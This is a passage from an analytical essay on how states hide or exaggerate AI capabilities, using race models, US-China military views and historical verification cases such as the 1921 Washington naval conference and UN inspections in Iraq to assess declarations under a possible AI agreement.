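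Analysts also have a reason to guess high, because people blame them more for missing a threat than for inventing one. In a hypothetical case, an analyst thinks a rival's hidden cluster is equally likely to have any number of chips up to 100,000, so the middle of the range is 50,000. If each chip the analyst misses brings four times as much blame as each imaginary one, the analyst can expect the least blame by reporting 80,000. A planner who takes this for a neutral estimate and adds a 25% margin will prepare for 100,000, the largest cluster the analyst thought possible, even though nobody has lied.

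A high estimate of a rival's capabilities then attracts supporters, because an armed service can use it to ask for money, a company to sell its products and a politician to attack opponents. The rival sees the resulting weapons but not the estimate behind them, and its own analysts repeat the process. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an online essay, makes the related point that what one government considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another.

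The American atomic bomb project began partly from fear of a German one. Germany did not have to exaggerate its progress, because American officials did not know how far its scientists had got. In 1947 Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein as saying that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites this remark, along with a historical account that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly going to lose the war. An expensive program can therefore continue after people stop believing what led them to start it.

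### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

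A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake it by choosing a safety level slightly below s − Δ. The laggard's expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e) × s if it lost. It gains nothing by overtaking if s is at most Δ / e, so the leader chooses Δ / e, or 1 if Δ / e is greater than 1. When e is 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, while one that is only 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1 and accepts a 90% chance of disaster.

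Teams that know only their own capability, x, choose a safety level of x / (1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. Teams that don't know even their own capability all choose µ / 2e, with the same maximum. The table gives the chance of disaster for two pairs of values.

| What the teams know | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 42% |

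(The formula printed in the 2013 paper would give 78% instead of 56%, because it has µ² where the calculation gives 2µ.)

Knowing a rival's capability can make the race more or less dangerous. A team that knows only its own strength takes risks if it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only when both teams are weak. Once each knows the other's strength, two strong teams will also take risks if they are closely matched. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that sharing information helps mainly when skill matters little and the teams are not very hostile.

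No team lies in this model. The next table uses invented numbers to extend it to a team that makes a false claim and is believed. Enmity is 0.5, and the team making the claim knows both teams' true capabilities.

| Real position of the team making the claim | What it claims | Chance of disaster if the rival knows the truth | Chance of disaster if the rival believes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 behind | 0.15 behind | 20% | 70% |
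| 0.4 behind | 0.4 ahead | 20% | 60% |
| 0.15 ahead | 0.4 ahead | 70% | 45% |
| 0.4 ahead | 0.15 ahead | 20% | 45% |

A laggard that exaggerates its capabilities makes the race more dangerous because it frightens the real leader into cutting corners on safety. The laggard also does worse. In the first row, it still loses the race, and its expected payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.15 because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. A laggard would therefore exaggerate only for a reason outside the model, such as deterring an attack.

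A leader that boasts about its AI capabilities makes the race less dangerous. A rival that thinks it is far behind expects to lose and takes more precautions, so the leader can take more too. If the leader hides most of its lead, the rival keeps trying to win, which makes the race more dangerous.

### When knowing more makes a race safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂ after subtracting what they spend on safety, the first wins with probability

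e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The race's decisiveness, m, is how reliably the better performer wins. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 2, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50.

Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety is more likely to bring victory. In an example with high enmity, public knowledge of both states' capabilities makes the race safer when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety drastically, especially when the race is decisive.

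Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four historical cases. They class the Space Race as a dangerous race in which both sides knew they were close. The United States underestimated Soviet progress until Sputnik, then launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990, without setting off a race. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is their example of states that know they are far behind and mostly choose not to compete.

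Their remaining case is the missile gap, where they suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing what it had. The United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965. But the case fits the model poorly. The danger in the model is an accident with a new technology, whereas the missile race was mostly about how many missiles each side had. The model also assumes that states make no systematic mistakes about their rivals, but many American officials were wrong about which side was ahead.

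Emery-Xu and colleagues do not model lying either, but their results suggest that a state can do harm by exaggerating how decisive the race is, as well as its own strength. If officials on both sides believe that a few months' lead in AI will be decisive, they will sacrifice more safety to gain it. In 2023 the three researchers warned that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could increase risk. AI has since improved quickly, and effort appears to bring results more reliably than it did then. If so, the race really has become more decisive, and accurate information about a close rival may be more dangerous than it was in 2023.

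A leading state's boast can also do less to calm a race when the laggard is hostile. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap reduces the danger when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. A very hostile laggard that believes it is far behind may take risks instead of giving up.

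A little experimental evidence supports this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led to unsafe development in a game. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further one, so players could not plan for a known finish. A rival's exaggerated lead might have the same effect on a government, though players in a game have little to lose and no generals or voters to consider.

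Even an honest warning can speed up a rival. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), one laboratory can prove that its AI has a dangerous capability without revealing how advanced its research is. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. If 20% of projects produce such a finding, and 70% of those but only 30% of the others have reached a major milestone, a rival should put the chance that the laboratory has reached it at 38% before any warning and 70% after one. The rival also learns from the warning that rushing is riskier, so it may speed up or slow down, depending on which consideration matters more.

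The same reasoning applies to the November reports that Anthropic and OpenAI staff thought their unreleased models might be impossible to contain. A foreign government could read the reports as a reason for caution or as evidence of how far ahead the Americans were. A state could also disguise a boast as a safety warning, which would be harder to dismiss than an open boast.

### How a small fear spreads

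In the race models, states worry about how strong a rival is, but they may also worry about what it wants. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how a small fear of an aggressive rival can make everyone arm, even if almost nobody wants to.

Two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If neither does, both get 0. A government that builds pays a cost, c, and gains a small amount, g, if the other hasn't built. A government that doesn't build loses d if the other has. Each knows its own cost but not the other's. If p is the chance that the other government builds, it pays to build whenever

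c < (1 − p) × g + p × d

Suppose g is 0.4, d is 10, and costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Governments with costs below 0.4, which are 5% of the total, build whatever their rivals do. Every other government therefore faces at least a 5% chance of an armed rival, which makes building worthwhile at any cost below 0.88. That raises the share of governments that build to 11%. Repeating the calculation gives 18%, 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%, so every government builds, although 95% of them would have preferred that neither side did.

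How far the fear spreads depends on what share of governments can build at low cost. If F(c) is the share with costs of c or less, every government builds when F(c) × d is at least c at every level of cost. The spread can stop if few governments have low costs, because the rest then have little reason to expect an armed rival. The spiral also requires each side to be unsure of the other's costs, so it cannot occur if everyone knows one government's costs.

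Exaggeration could set off a spiral by increasing d, the harm a government expects from being unprepared. Suppose 20% of governments have building costs of 4 or less. When d is 10, F(c) × d is only 2 at a cost of 4, so the fear may stop spreading there. If a rival's boasts about AI weapons convince governments that d is 25, F(c) × d rises to 5, which exceeds the cost, and the fear can spread past that point. Commercial data centers may also make building cheap for many governments. Baliga and Sjöström consider neither possibility.

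They do find that cheap talk can prevent almost all of this arming when aggressive governments are rare enough. The most and least aggressive governments send a friendly message, while moderately tough ones send a hostile one. Two friendly messages usually lead to restraint. Two hostile messages always do, because each side then knows that the other cares mainly about matching it. If one side sends a friendly message and the other a hostile one, both build. Talks between real governments have had mixed results. In 1935 Britain accepted a naval agreement with Hitler, who had no intention of keeping it.

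In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply a similar argument to superintelligence. The title refers to proposals for an American project like the one that built the atomic bomb. A race would risk war with rivals, loss of control over the AI, and a concentration of power that could end democracy at home. If these dangers are as serious as the case for racing implies, they argue, each state should prefer mutual restraint to winning. But neither can be sure the other will hold back.

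They illustrate the dilemma with payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0.) If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it expects 10p from holding back and 1 + p from racing, so it should hold back if p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

This low threshold depends on how bad a race would be. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, a state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back. Secret programs and boasts about winning both reduce that confidence. A leader who exaggerates the benefits of winning may do more damage, because a rival that believes the prize is worth the danger will race whatever others do.

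### What Chinese researchers fear

Mistrust over AI exists in practice as well as in models. In September 2026, analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warned that the United States and China risked driving humanity "off a cliff".

The best public evidence of Chinese military views is a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chris Buckley, the newspaper's chief China correspondent, found that military researchers feared American AI could help find and destroy China's nuclear missiles. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could use AI to cut nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis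 ne détruise ses missiles* (Noude, 2026) attributes these fears to only some of China's military researchers.

These doubts matter because China's nuclear deterrent depends on enough of its missiles surviving an attack to strike back. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that China has about 620 warheads, and forecasters widely expect it to have roughly 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each keep about 1,800 warheads deployed. China has built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts and test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026.

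The fear seems to rest more on what AI could do than on what the researchers have observed. The 90-second figure describes a possible American system, and no public evidence shows that AI can find well-hidden missiles or submarines. But American secrecy makes the fear hard to dismiss, since a state with such a capability would have good reason to hide it. China's missile and submarine forces could also use the studies to ask for more money. Published papers don't show what Xi Jinping and his commanders privately believe, although Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that the risks are a major concern in Beijing.

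It is unclear how much of China's nuclear buildup is due to AI. American officials were already reporting on the buildup in 2021, so AI cannot be the original cause, but it may be a reason to continue. China is also testing AI to help its own missiles evade defenses.

Some American writing could reinforce the fear. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, argues that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s. The leading country might then build what it needed to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike before the rival could build countermeasures. This is a forecast, and it depends more on cheap production than on finding hidden missiles, but a worried reader in Beijing might still take it as a sign of what Americans hope to do.

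### What American officials say about China

At a defense conference in California in December 2026, Senator Mike Rounds said China was adding AI and quantum computing to its battle networks "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined", according to *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks* (Trevithick, 2026). These networks combine data from satellites, aircraft and ships so that missiles can hit distant targets. Rounds sits on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, so he may have seen classified evidence that the public can't check. He gave no measurement of the pace.

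Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, has said that China could overtake the United States in technology. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported the remark to Chinese readers in *五角大楼承认中国有可能在科技竞赛中超越美国* (2026), whose headline describes it as an admission by the Pentagon. Michael was making a prediction, and his office would benefit from a larger research budget. Sputnik also has an interest in making the United States look weak. A warning meant to win support in Washington can therefore reach Beijing as evidence of Chinese strength.

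The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers AI and undersea competition. Congress created the commission to report on how trade with China affects national security, so its job is largely to look for dangers. In 2024 it recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that could match human abilities. The recommendation shows how directly a belief about a rival can lead to a proposal for a large program, though Katzke and Futerman note that it had not yet had much influence on policy.

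*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS study of whether China's military is ready for battle, is a less alarming source. It includes a chapter on exploiting Chinese weaknesses and draws on interviews with military personnel from countries including the United States, Japan, India and Taiwan who have encountered Chinese forces. People who have watched a Chinese ship or aircraft at work have better evidence of its crew's performance than people who have only read about its equipment. But they can't see most of the software inside, so they may still underestimate Chinese AI.

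### Who gains from a high estimate

Horacio Rozanski, who sat on the same panel as Rounds, is the chief executive of Booz Allen, a defense contractor that specializes in AI, intelligence and cybersecurity. He said that advanced Nvidia chips could be used in weapons and would speed up the technology. He was probably right about the chips, but his company sells the kind of system that a worried Pentagon would buy, which is a reason to look for other evidence.

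*The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026), an opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that the government and large technology companies are using fear of China to persuade skeptical Americans to support building AI infrastructure quickly. The companies do have a motive, since a national emergency makes it easier to get permits, contracts and lighter regulation. But the motive doesn't show that the fear is unfounded, and the companies would build many of these data centers for commercial reasons anyway.

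Others gain from low estimates of Chinese AI. A chip company that wants to sell to China would like officials to think that the Chinese military can do little with its chips. A government that has promised voters a lead over China may also prefer not to hear that the lead has disappeared. American estimates can therefore be too high or too low, depending on whose interests prevail. During the missile gap, fewer groups had a reason to favor low estimates, because no American company was trying to sell missile parts to the Soviet Union.

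### The case that bluffs would fail quickly

Rivals may observe each other's AI well enough to expose most exaggerations within months. Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that these researchers have used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train AI for defense. They can therefore learn what those models can do without relying on American speeches. American analysts can likewise test Chinese models that anyone can download. Soviet and American engineers could not test each other's missiles this way.

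States can also learn about rivals' AI programs from published research and spying. Buckley could review over 100 Chinese studies because China's military researchers publish so much. Even the Manhattan Project leaked, and Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be very hard to hide, because rivals could watch its data centers, electricity use, supply chains and researchers.

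That argument is weaker than it was in 2024. Katzke and Futerman assumed that such a project would need the largest data centers, but conceded that better algorithms could make it harder to detect. Anthropic's figures on the computing power behind its 2026 models suggest that this has begun.

Rivals can probably judge each other's general AI models fairly well but their military uses of AI poorly. A government that falsely claimed to have the world's best chatbot would soon be exposed, but it could pretend for much longer that it had connected an ordinary model to its missiles, sensors and command posts, because outsiders couldn't test the result. Even a short bluff can have lasting effects if it influences one year's budget.

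Better information about commercial models would also do little to reassure the Chinese researchers worried about their missiles. They can use an American model every day without learning whether the US Navy has combined it with secret sonar data to track their submarines. Washington could tell them it has no such capability, but it would say the same if it had one.

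## What hiding and exaggeration do to declarations under an AI agreement

A declaration regime would turn such assurances into formal reports, and other members could check at least some of them. A state that fears sabotage or plans to surprise its rivals has reason to report too little, while one that wants to deter rivals or strengthen its bargaining position may report too much.

### What states might declare

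Nearly every country already makes declarations about nuclear material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that states must report how much of it they have and where. Under some treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union also told each other the number, type and location of the weapons those treaties limited.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes bilateral AI agreements, in which two states might limit the size of training runs, and multilateral treaties with an inspection body. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, which compares eight proposals, states would bring most existing chips under control by declaring them when they join. One proposal would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor clusters of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, while two others would ban only runs above 10²⁷. Most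 of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so under the higher limit a state could truthfully declare that it had done no banned training and still have an excellent model.

Other rules would require states to declare what their models can do. Baker's examples include a rule that developers must stop training a model once its ability to attack computer networks reaches a set level. The table lists five things states might declare. The ways to misreport them are inferences, not recorded cases.

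| What a state declares | How it could understate | How it could overstate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Leave out chips, or say they are of a type the agreement doesn't cover | Count broken chips, or chips it has only ordered |
| Sites | Omit a data center on a military base | List a half-empty or unfinished building |
| Training runs | Split one large run into several small ones | Report a failed run as a success |
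| Tested capabilities | Test the model without its best tools | Train the model on the test answers |
| Military uses | Call a targeting system an office tool | Call ordinary software AI |

### How false declarations discredit true ones

Suppose that 30 of 100 states have strong AI programs, and that each state declares its capability as "high" or "low".

| Who lies | "High" declarers that are strong | "Low" declarers that are strong |
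|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 0% |
| Half of the strong states | 100% | 18% |
| 30% of the weak states | 59% | 0% |
| Both groups | 42% | 23% |

If only strong states lie, a "high" declaration is still completely reliable, and if only weak states lie, a "low" one is. When both groups lie, an analyst learns little from either declaration. In the last row, 15 strong states and 21 weak ones declare "high", while 15 strong and 49 weak declare "low". Without any declarations, an analyst would put the chance that a given state is strong at 30%. A "high" declaration raises that only to 42%, and a "low" one lowers it only to 23%.

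Hiding and exaggeration also partly cancel out in the totals. In the last row, 36 states declare "high", close to the true number of 30, although 36 of the 100 declarations are false. False declarations harm honest states too, because others will think a strong state that truthfully declares "high" is probably weak. That state may then stop relying on declarations and demonstrate its strength in a more dangerous way.

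### Why overstatements are harder to disprove

A state that understates its AI program is claiming to have nothing beyond what it has declared. Inspectors can disprove this by finding a single undeclared data center, though no number of inspections that find nothing can fully prove it. If a state exaggerates, inspectors can't disprove its claim by failing to find what it says it has. The state can refuse to show it on grounds of secrecy, and because an honest state with a powerful secret system might do the same, the refusal is weak evidence of a lie.

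Inspections therefore catch more hiding than exaggeration. If inspectors expose 9 of the 15 strong states that declared "low", only 6 of the remaining 55 "low" declarers are strong, which lowers the strong share of that group from 23% to 11%. The "high" declarations are no more reliable than before, because 21 of those 36 states are still weak and refuse to show what they have.

Britain used secrecy to protect an inflated reputation between the world wars. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes how the Admiralty opposed arms inspections partly because British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which the head of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that the French would stop believing the promise if they saw the stocks. Other governments overestimated Britain's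 strength, so it did not need to declare a false figure.

### Motives for overstating: the naval conference of 1921

A state might overstate what it has to deter a rival, or to get a higher baseline before everyone makes cuts. If an agreement cuts each state's compute by 30%, a state that has 100,000 chips but declares 140,000 may keep 98,000, so it gives up only 2,000. A state might also announce projects it never meant to finish, so that it can trade them away.

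The Washington naval conference of 1921 offers a partial test of these motives. On November 12 Charles Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed that the naval powers scrap the large warships they were building and start no new ones for ten years. His plan treated Japan's new battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished. Japanese newspapers objected that the ship was already in commission. The navy had commissioned her on October 24, less than three weeks before Hughes spoke, but she was still fitting out when the conference met, according to Old Tokyo's *Imperial Japanese Navy battleship Mutsu, c. 1925*. The newspapers' claim was formally true but somewhat exaggerated how ready she was. Other governments could learn a battleship's condition easily enough, so the dispute was mostly about what counted as complete.

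The baseline motive fits this case best. Press reports at the time said that the proposed ratio of American, British and Japanese strength counted a half-built ship as half a ship, so Japan would be credited with more tonnage if the *Mutsu* counted as complete. Deterrence fits less well, since nobody doubted that Japan would soon have the ship. National pride also mattered, because schoolchildren's donations had helped pay for it. It is unclear how far Japan would have gone to keep the ship. Navy General Board, a naval history website, says Japan made keeping it non-negotiable, but *The Naval Ratio*, a newspaper report from that December, says Japan accepted the ratio unconditionally and added "an earnest plea" for the ship.

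Japan kept the *Mutsu*, but its rivals demanded compensation. The United States completed two more battleships, and Britain won the right to build two new 35,000-ton ships in return for scrapping four older ones. This raised the limits for all three navies, so Japan gained little or nothing relative to the other two.

Britain's four G3 warships are the clearer example of a bargaining chip. Britain ordered these huge ships a few weeks before the conference. According to Navy General Board, historians agree that Britain made the orders official then purely as bargaining chips and that the Treasury never intended to pay for them. The final accounts still listed all four among the ships Britain was giving up. Both examples come from one conference, so they can't show how often states exaggerate in their declarations.

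A government could use the same tactic with AI by announcing ten data centers shortly before talks began and then offering to cancel five. Negotiators could reduce the advantage by counting only chips that were running on a date before anyone proposed the talks. They would also have to define when a data center is complete, because one with all its chips installed but no power connection is in much the same position as the *Mutsu*.

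### Iraq's disbelieved declarations

Iraq understated its weapons programs in 1991, and when it later told the truth, nobody believed it. After the Gulf War, the United Nations (UN) Security Council ordered Iraq to give up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and longer-range missiles, and made relief from economic sanctions depend on its cooperation with inspectors. A special commission, UNSCOM, handled everything except the nuclear program, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled. The IAEA had inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites before the war and missed a large secret effort to enrich uranium.

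*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter, reconstructs Iraq's decisions from captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings and from CIA studies done after the 2003 invasion. Saddam first ordered his scientists to resume work on enriching uranium. Soon, fearing another attack, he changed his mind and told his officials to destroy the weapons and cover up the programs. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who oversaw the programs, advised declaring only what the UN and the IAEA already knew. Iraq then secretly destroyed its weapons in the summer of 1991. War on the Rocks points out that it did not keep the documents that could have proved this.

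To hide its centrifuge work, Iraq stripped the laboratory building to its frame, removed the topsoil and built an exact replica without traces of enriched uranium. When inspectors asked for a better explanation of Al-Atheer, where Iraq had worked on designing a bomb, Saddam let them destroy its eight buildings rather than admit what they were for. Iraq usually denied a program until inspectors had evidence of it, then admitted only what they had evidence of. American officials called this "cheat and retreat".

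On August 7, 1995, Kamil defected to Jordan. Iraq had admitted the month before that it once had a biological weapons program, but had denied putting biological agents into weapons. Kamil told inspectors that Iraq had filled missile warheads with them. Iraqi officials rushed to disclose everything he might reveal. They packed boxes with documents, videotapes and microfiches, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm, and hinted that inspectors should look there.

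In 2004 the CIA concluded that Iraq's new disclosures had been a genuine attempt to come clean and that major concealment had ended in 1995. But at the time, some of the disclosures went beyond anything the UN had suspected, and foreign governments concluded that Iraq was a skilled deceiver that confessed only when caught.

Telling the truth could increase suspicion, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose inspectors first think there is a 50% chance that a state is hiding weapons, and believe they would find hidden weapons 80% of the time. After finding nothing, they should lower the chance to 17%. The state then confesses to an old program that they had missed for years. If they now think they would find hidden weapons only 20% of the time, finding nothing is much weaker evidence that there are none, and the chance rises to 44%.

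Iraq also lost hope that honesty would bring relief from sanctions. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, publicly disagreed with countries that wanted to lift the sanctions if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Shortly before Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, he assured them, "We have nothing; not even one screw", as he worried that even they might think he was hiding something.

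Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. Hans Blix, who led them, recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and provide people for interviews. The inspectors dealt with missiles that could fly about 30 kilometers beyond the permitted range. The United States invaded in March 2003, and the investigators it sent afterwards found that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

### Why Iraq could not convince anyone

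For years, the most common explanation for Iraq's failure to prove it had disarmed was that Saddam wanted to leave doubt, so that Iran, Israel and rebels at home would still fear him. Baliga and Sjöström shared this view. Iraq's fear of Iran was real, and Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first director, concluded from years of talks with senior Iraqi officials that rivalry with Iran had inspired all of Iraq's secret weapons programs, according to the Carnegie Endowment. That rivalry explains why Iraq had wanted the weapons, but it doesn't explain why Iraq failed to prove they were gone.

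In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues instead that Iraq had cheated but could not come clean. New revelations made the UN less likely to lift the sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place. In a talk based on new Iraqi sources, she explained that by 2002 admitting past deception would have strengthened the American case for war. The Iraqi government also struggled to control its own staff. In the summary of another talk, the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, she notes that officials acted as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995.

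*Sanctions with Inspectors* builds on her argument but says it blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. It argues instead that Washington never gave Iraq good reason to think compliance would end the punishment. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, emphasize Saddam's personal safety. Iraq mostly obstructed visits to his palaces and the security office that both hid the weapons programs and guarded him. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

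These last three explanations are compatible, and the evidence for them is better than the evidence that Saddam created doubt on purpose. In the recordings, he and his advisers discuss at length how to get the sanctions lifted. *Sanctions with Inspectors* and Koblentz both looked for evidence that he was bluffing Iran and found none. He could have kept such a motive to himself, and he did hope at first to restart the programs later. But if he had wanted to be feared, he would have had little reason to hand over boxes of evidence in 1995.

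The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes Iraq's situation as "coercive disarmament, not an arms control accord". A state that joined an AI agreement voluntarily would probably have more reason to cooperate, but its honesty could be even harder to prove. Iraq could have invited inspectors to watch it destroy its missiles, but a government that deletes a banned AI model in front of inspectors still can't prove that no copy exists.

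### Monitoring that reveals too much

Saddam's fear for his safety illustrates a wider problem. Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely limit their weapons by agreement, although arming is expensive and monitoring could in principle expose any cheating. They answer that monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

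In their model, one state may secretly arm while the other watches. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state will keep the agreement if

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects a program that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, and a cheater loses it once the program is discovered or succeeds. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished, and k is the program's cost.

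With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 1 for S, 6 for G and 0.1 for k, monitoring must catch at least 44% of unfinished programs. If monitoring that catches more than 60% would also reveal where to strike, an agreement is possible when monitoring catches between 44% and 60%. If the secret program becomes faster, raising λ to 0.15, the minimum rises to 76%, and no level of monitoring satisfies both states. Fast progress in AI could therefore prevent an agreement even if inspectors remained just as effective.

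Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in three cases. The first is the 1920s and 1930s, when naval treaties needed no inspections because spies and newspapers could easily follow the construction of a battleship. The same governments failed to limit air forces, partly because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspectors could have checked for this, but Britain, for one, did not want them to see its weaknesses. The second case is Iraq, and the third is the Cold War, when the superpowers mostly limited weapons that satellites could count.

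AI looks more like aircraft than battleships, since companies and armies can use the same chips. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons. The trade-off probably also varies with what a state declares. Counting chips would reveal fairly little, but checking military uses would require inspecting the systems that a state most wants to hide.

Their theory may explain too much, because officials can call almost any inspection they dislike a security threat. Soviet leaders eventually decided that their own military's objections to inspections had more to do with bureaucratic waste and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. Vaynman also emphasizes domestic politics in a 2026 book, arguing that a change of leaders or social unrest can make rivals uncertain enough to try an agreement, sometimes with very intrusive checks.

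### Remedies and what each can correct

No remedy works equally well against understatement and overstatement. The judgments in the table are inferences from the cases above and from proposals for AI.

| Remedy | Against understatement | Against overstatement | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and power instead of abilities | Helps, because inspectors can count them | Helps, because boasts about abilities no longer count | Better algorithms |
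| Measure chips and power independently | Strong for large sites | Strong if inspectors have access | Small or hidden sites |
| Inspections that reveal only compliance | Strong at declared sites | Takes away the excuse of secrecy | Undeclared sites |
| Confidential testing | Weak, because a state can hide its best model | Strong | Choosing fair tests |
| Penalties for overstatement | None | Strong if automatic | Governments may not enforce them |

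An agreement that requires states to declare their chips, rather than how capable their models are, leaves less room to hide or exaggerate, because a chip count is a definite number and capability is open to dispute. But chip counts are a poorer guide to danger, because they ignore the quality of a state's algorithms. Declaring a measure such as perplexity would track ability more closely, but states could game it more easily.

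Inspectors can check a declared chip count against a data center's power use. A data center with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts, so one with 100,000 should use about 100. If a state declares 100,000 chips but its meter shows 20 megawatts, most of the chips are idle or don't exist. The state might say it had switched them off, but inspectors could then ask to see them running.

Finding undeclared sites is harder. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts if nobody is trying to hide them. A program that classified satellite images found every site above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A data center with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. If a state hides its data centers, nobody can rule out a secret one with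 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

At the chip speed assumed earlier, even 10,000 chips, the lower end of that range, could do 10²⁶ operations in less than ten months. That is enough to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models, although developing such models also takes many experiments.

Tracking new chips from the factory is easier, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips and only three firms make the special memory they need. But this tracking can't locate the chips that states already have. Researchers have not traced 4.5 million chips to a company, and they attribute 1.12 million of those to China.

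Nuclear inspections have had the same weakness. Baker finds that an earlier verification system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed secret ones, but he finds no known major failure in the strongest systems. Those all grew out of weaker ones, and he recommends starting with a limited system for AI that states can expand.

Inspections can be designed to reveal only whether a state is complying. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed on a version of this in 1987, in a treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators had earlier demanded inspections anywhere at any time, but then realized they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. They instead proposed access to one production plant, with a sensor at the exit that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but revealed nothing about the design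 of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman say this change and a Soviet reassessment of the risks made the treaty possible.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes something similar for AI. Equipment would monitor the link between a data center's clusters and the outside world and produce evidence of how the state was using its compute, without relying on chips that both sides trust. The proposal doesn't cover undeclared compute. Such methods could show that a state had done no more training than it declared, but they could not measure how dangerous the resulting model was, which is the problem Fujimoto and Benz identified.

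A neutral body could also limit what a rival learns by inspecting everything and reporting only whether a state has complied. Both sides would have to trust it to report cheating and to keep out spies. The CIA used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq, so a government could reasonably refuse such an arrangement.

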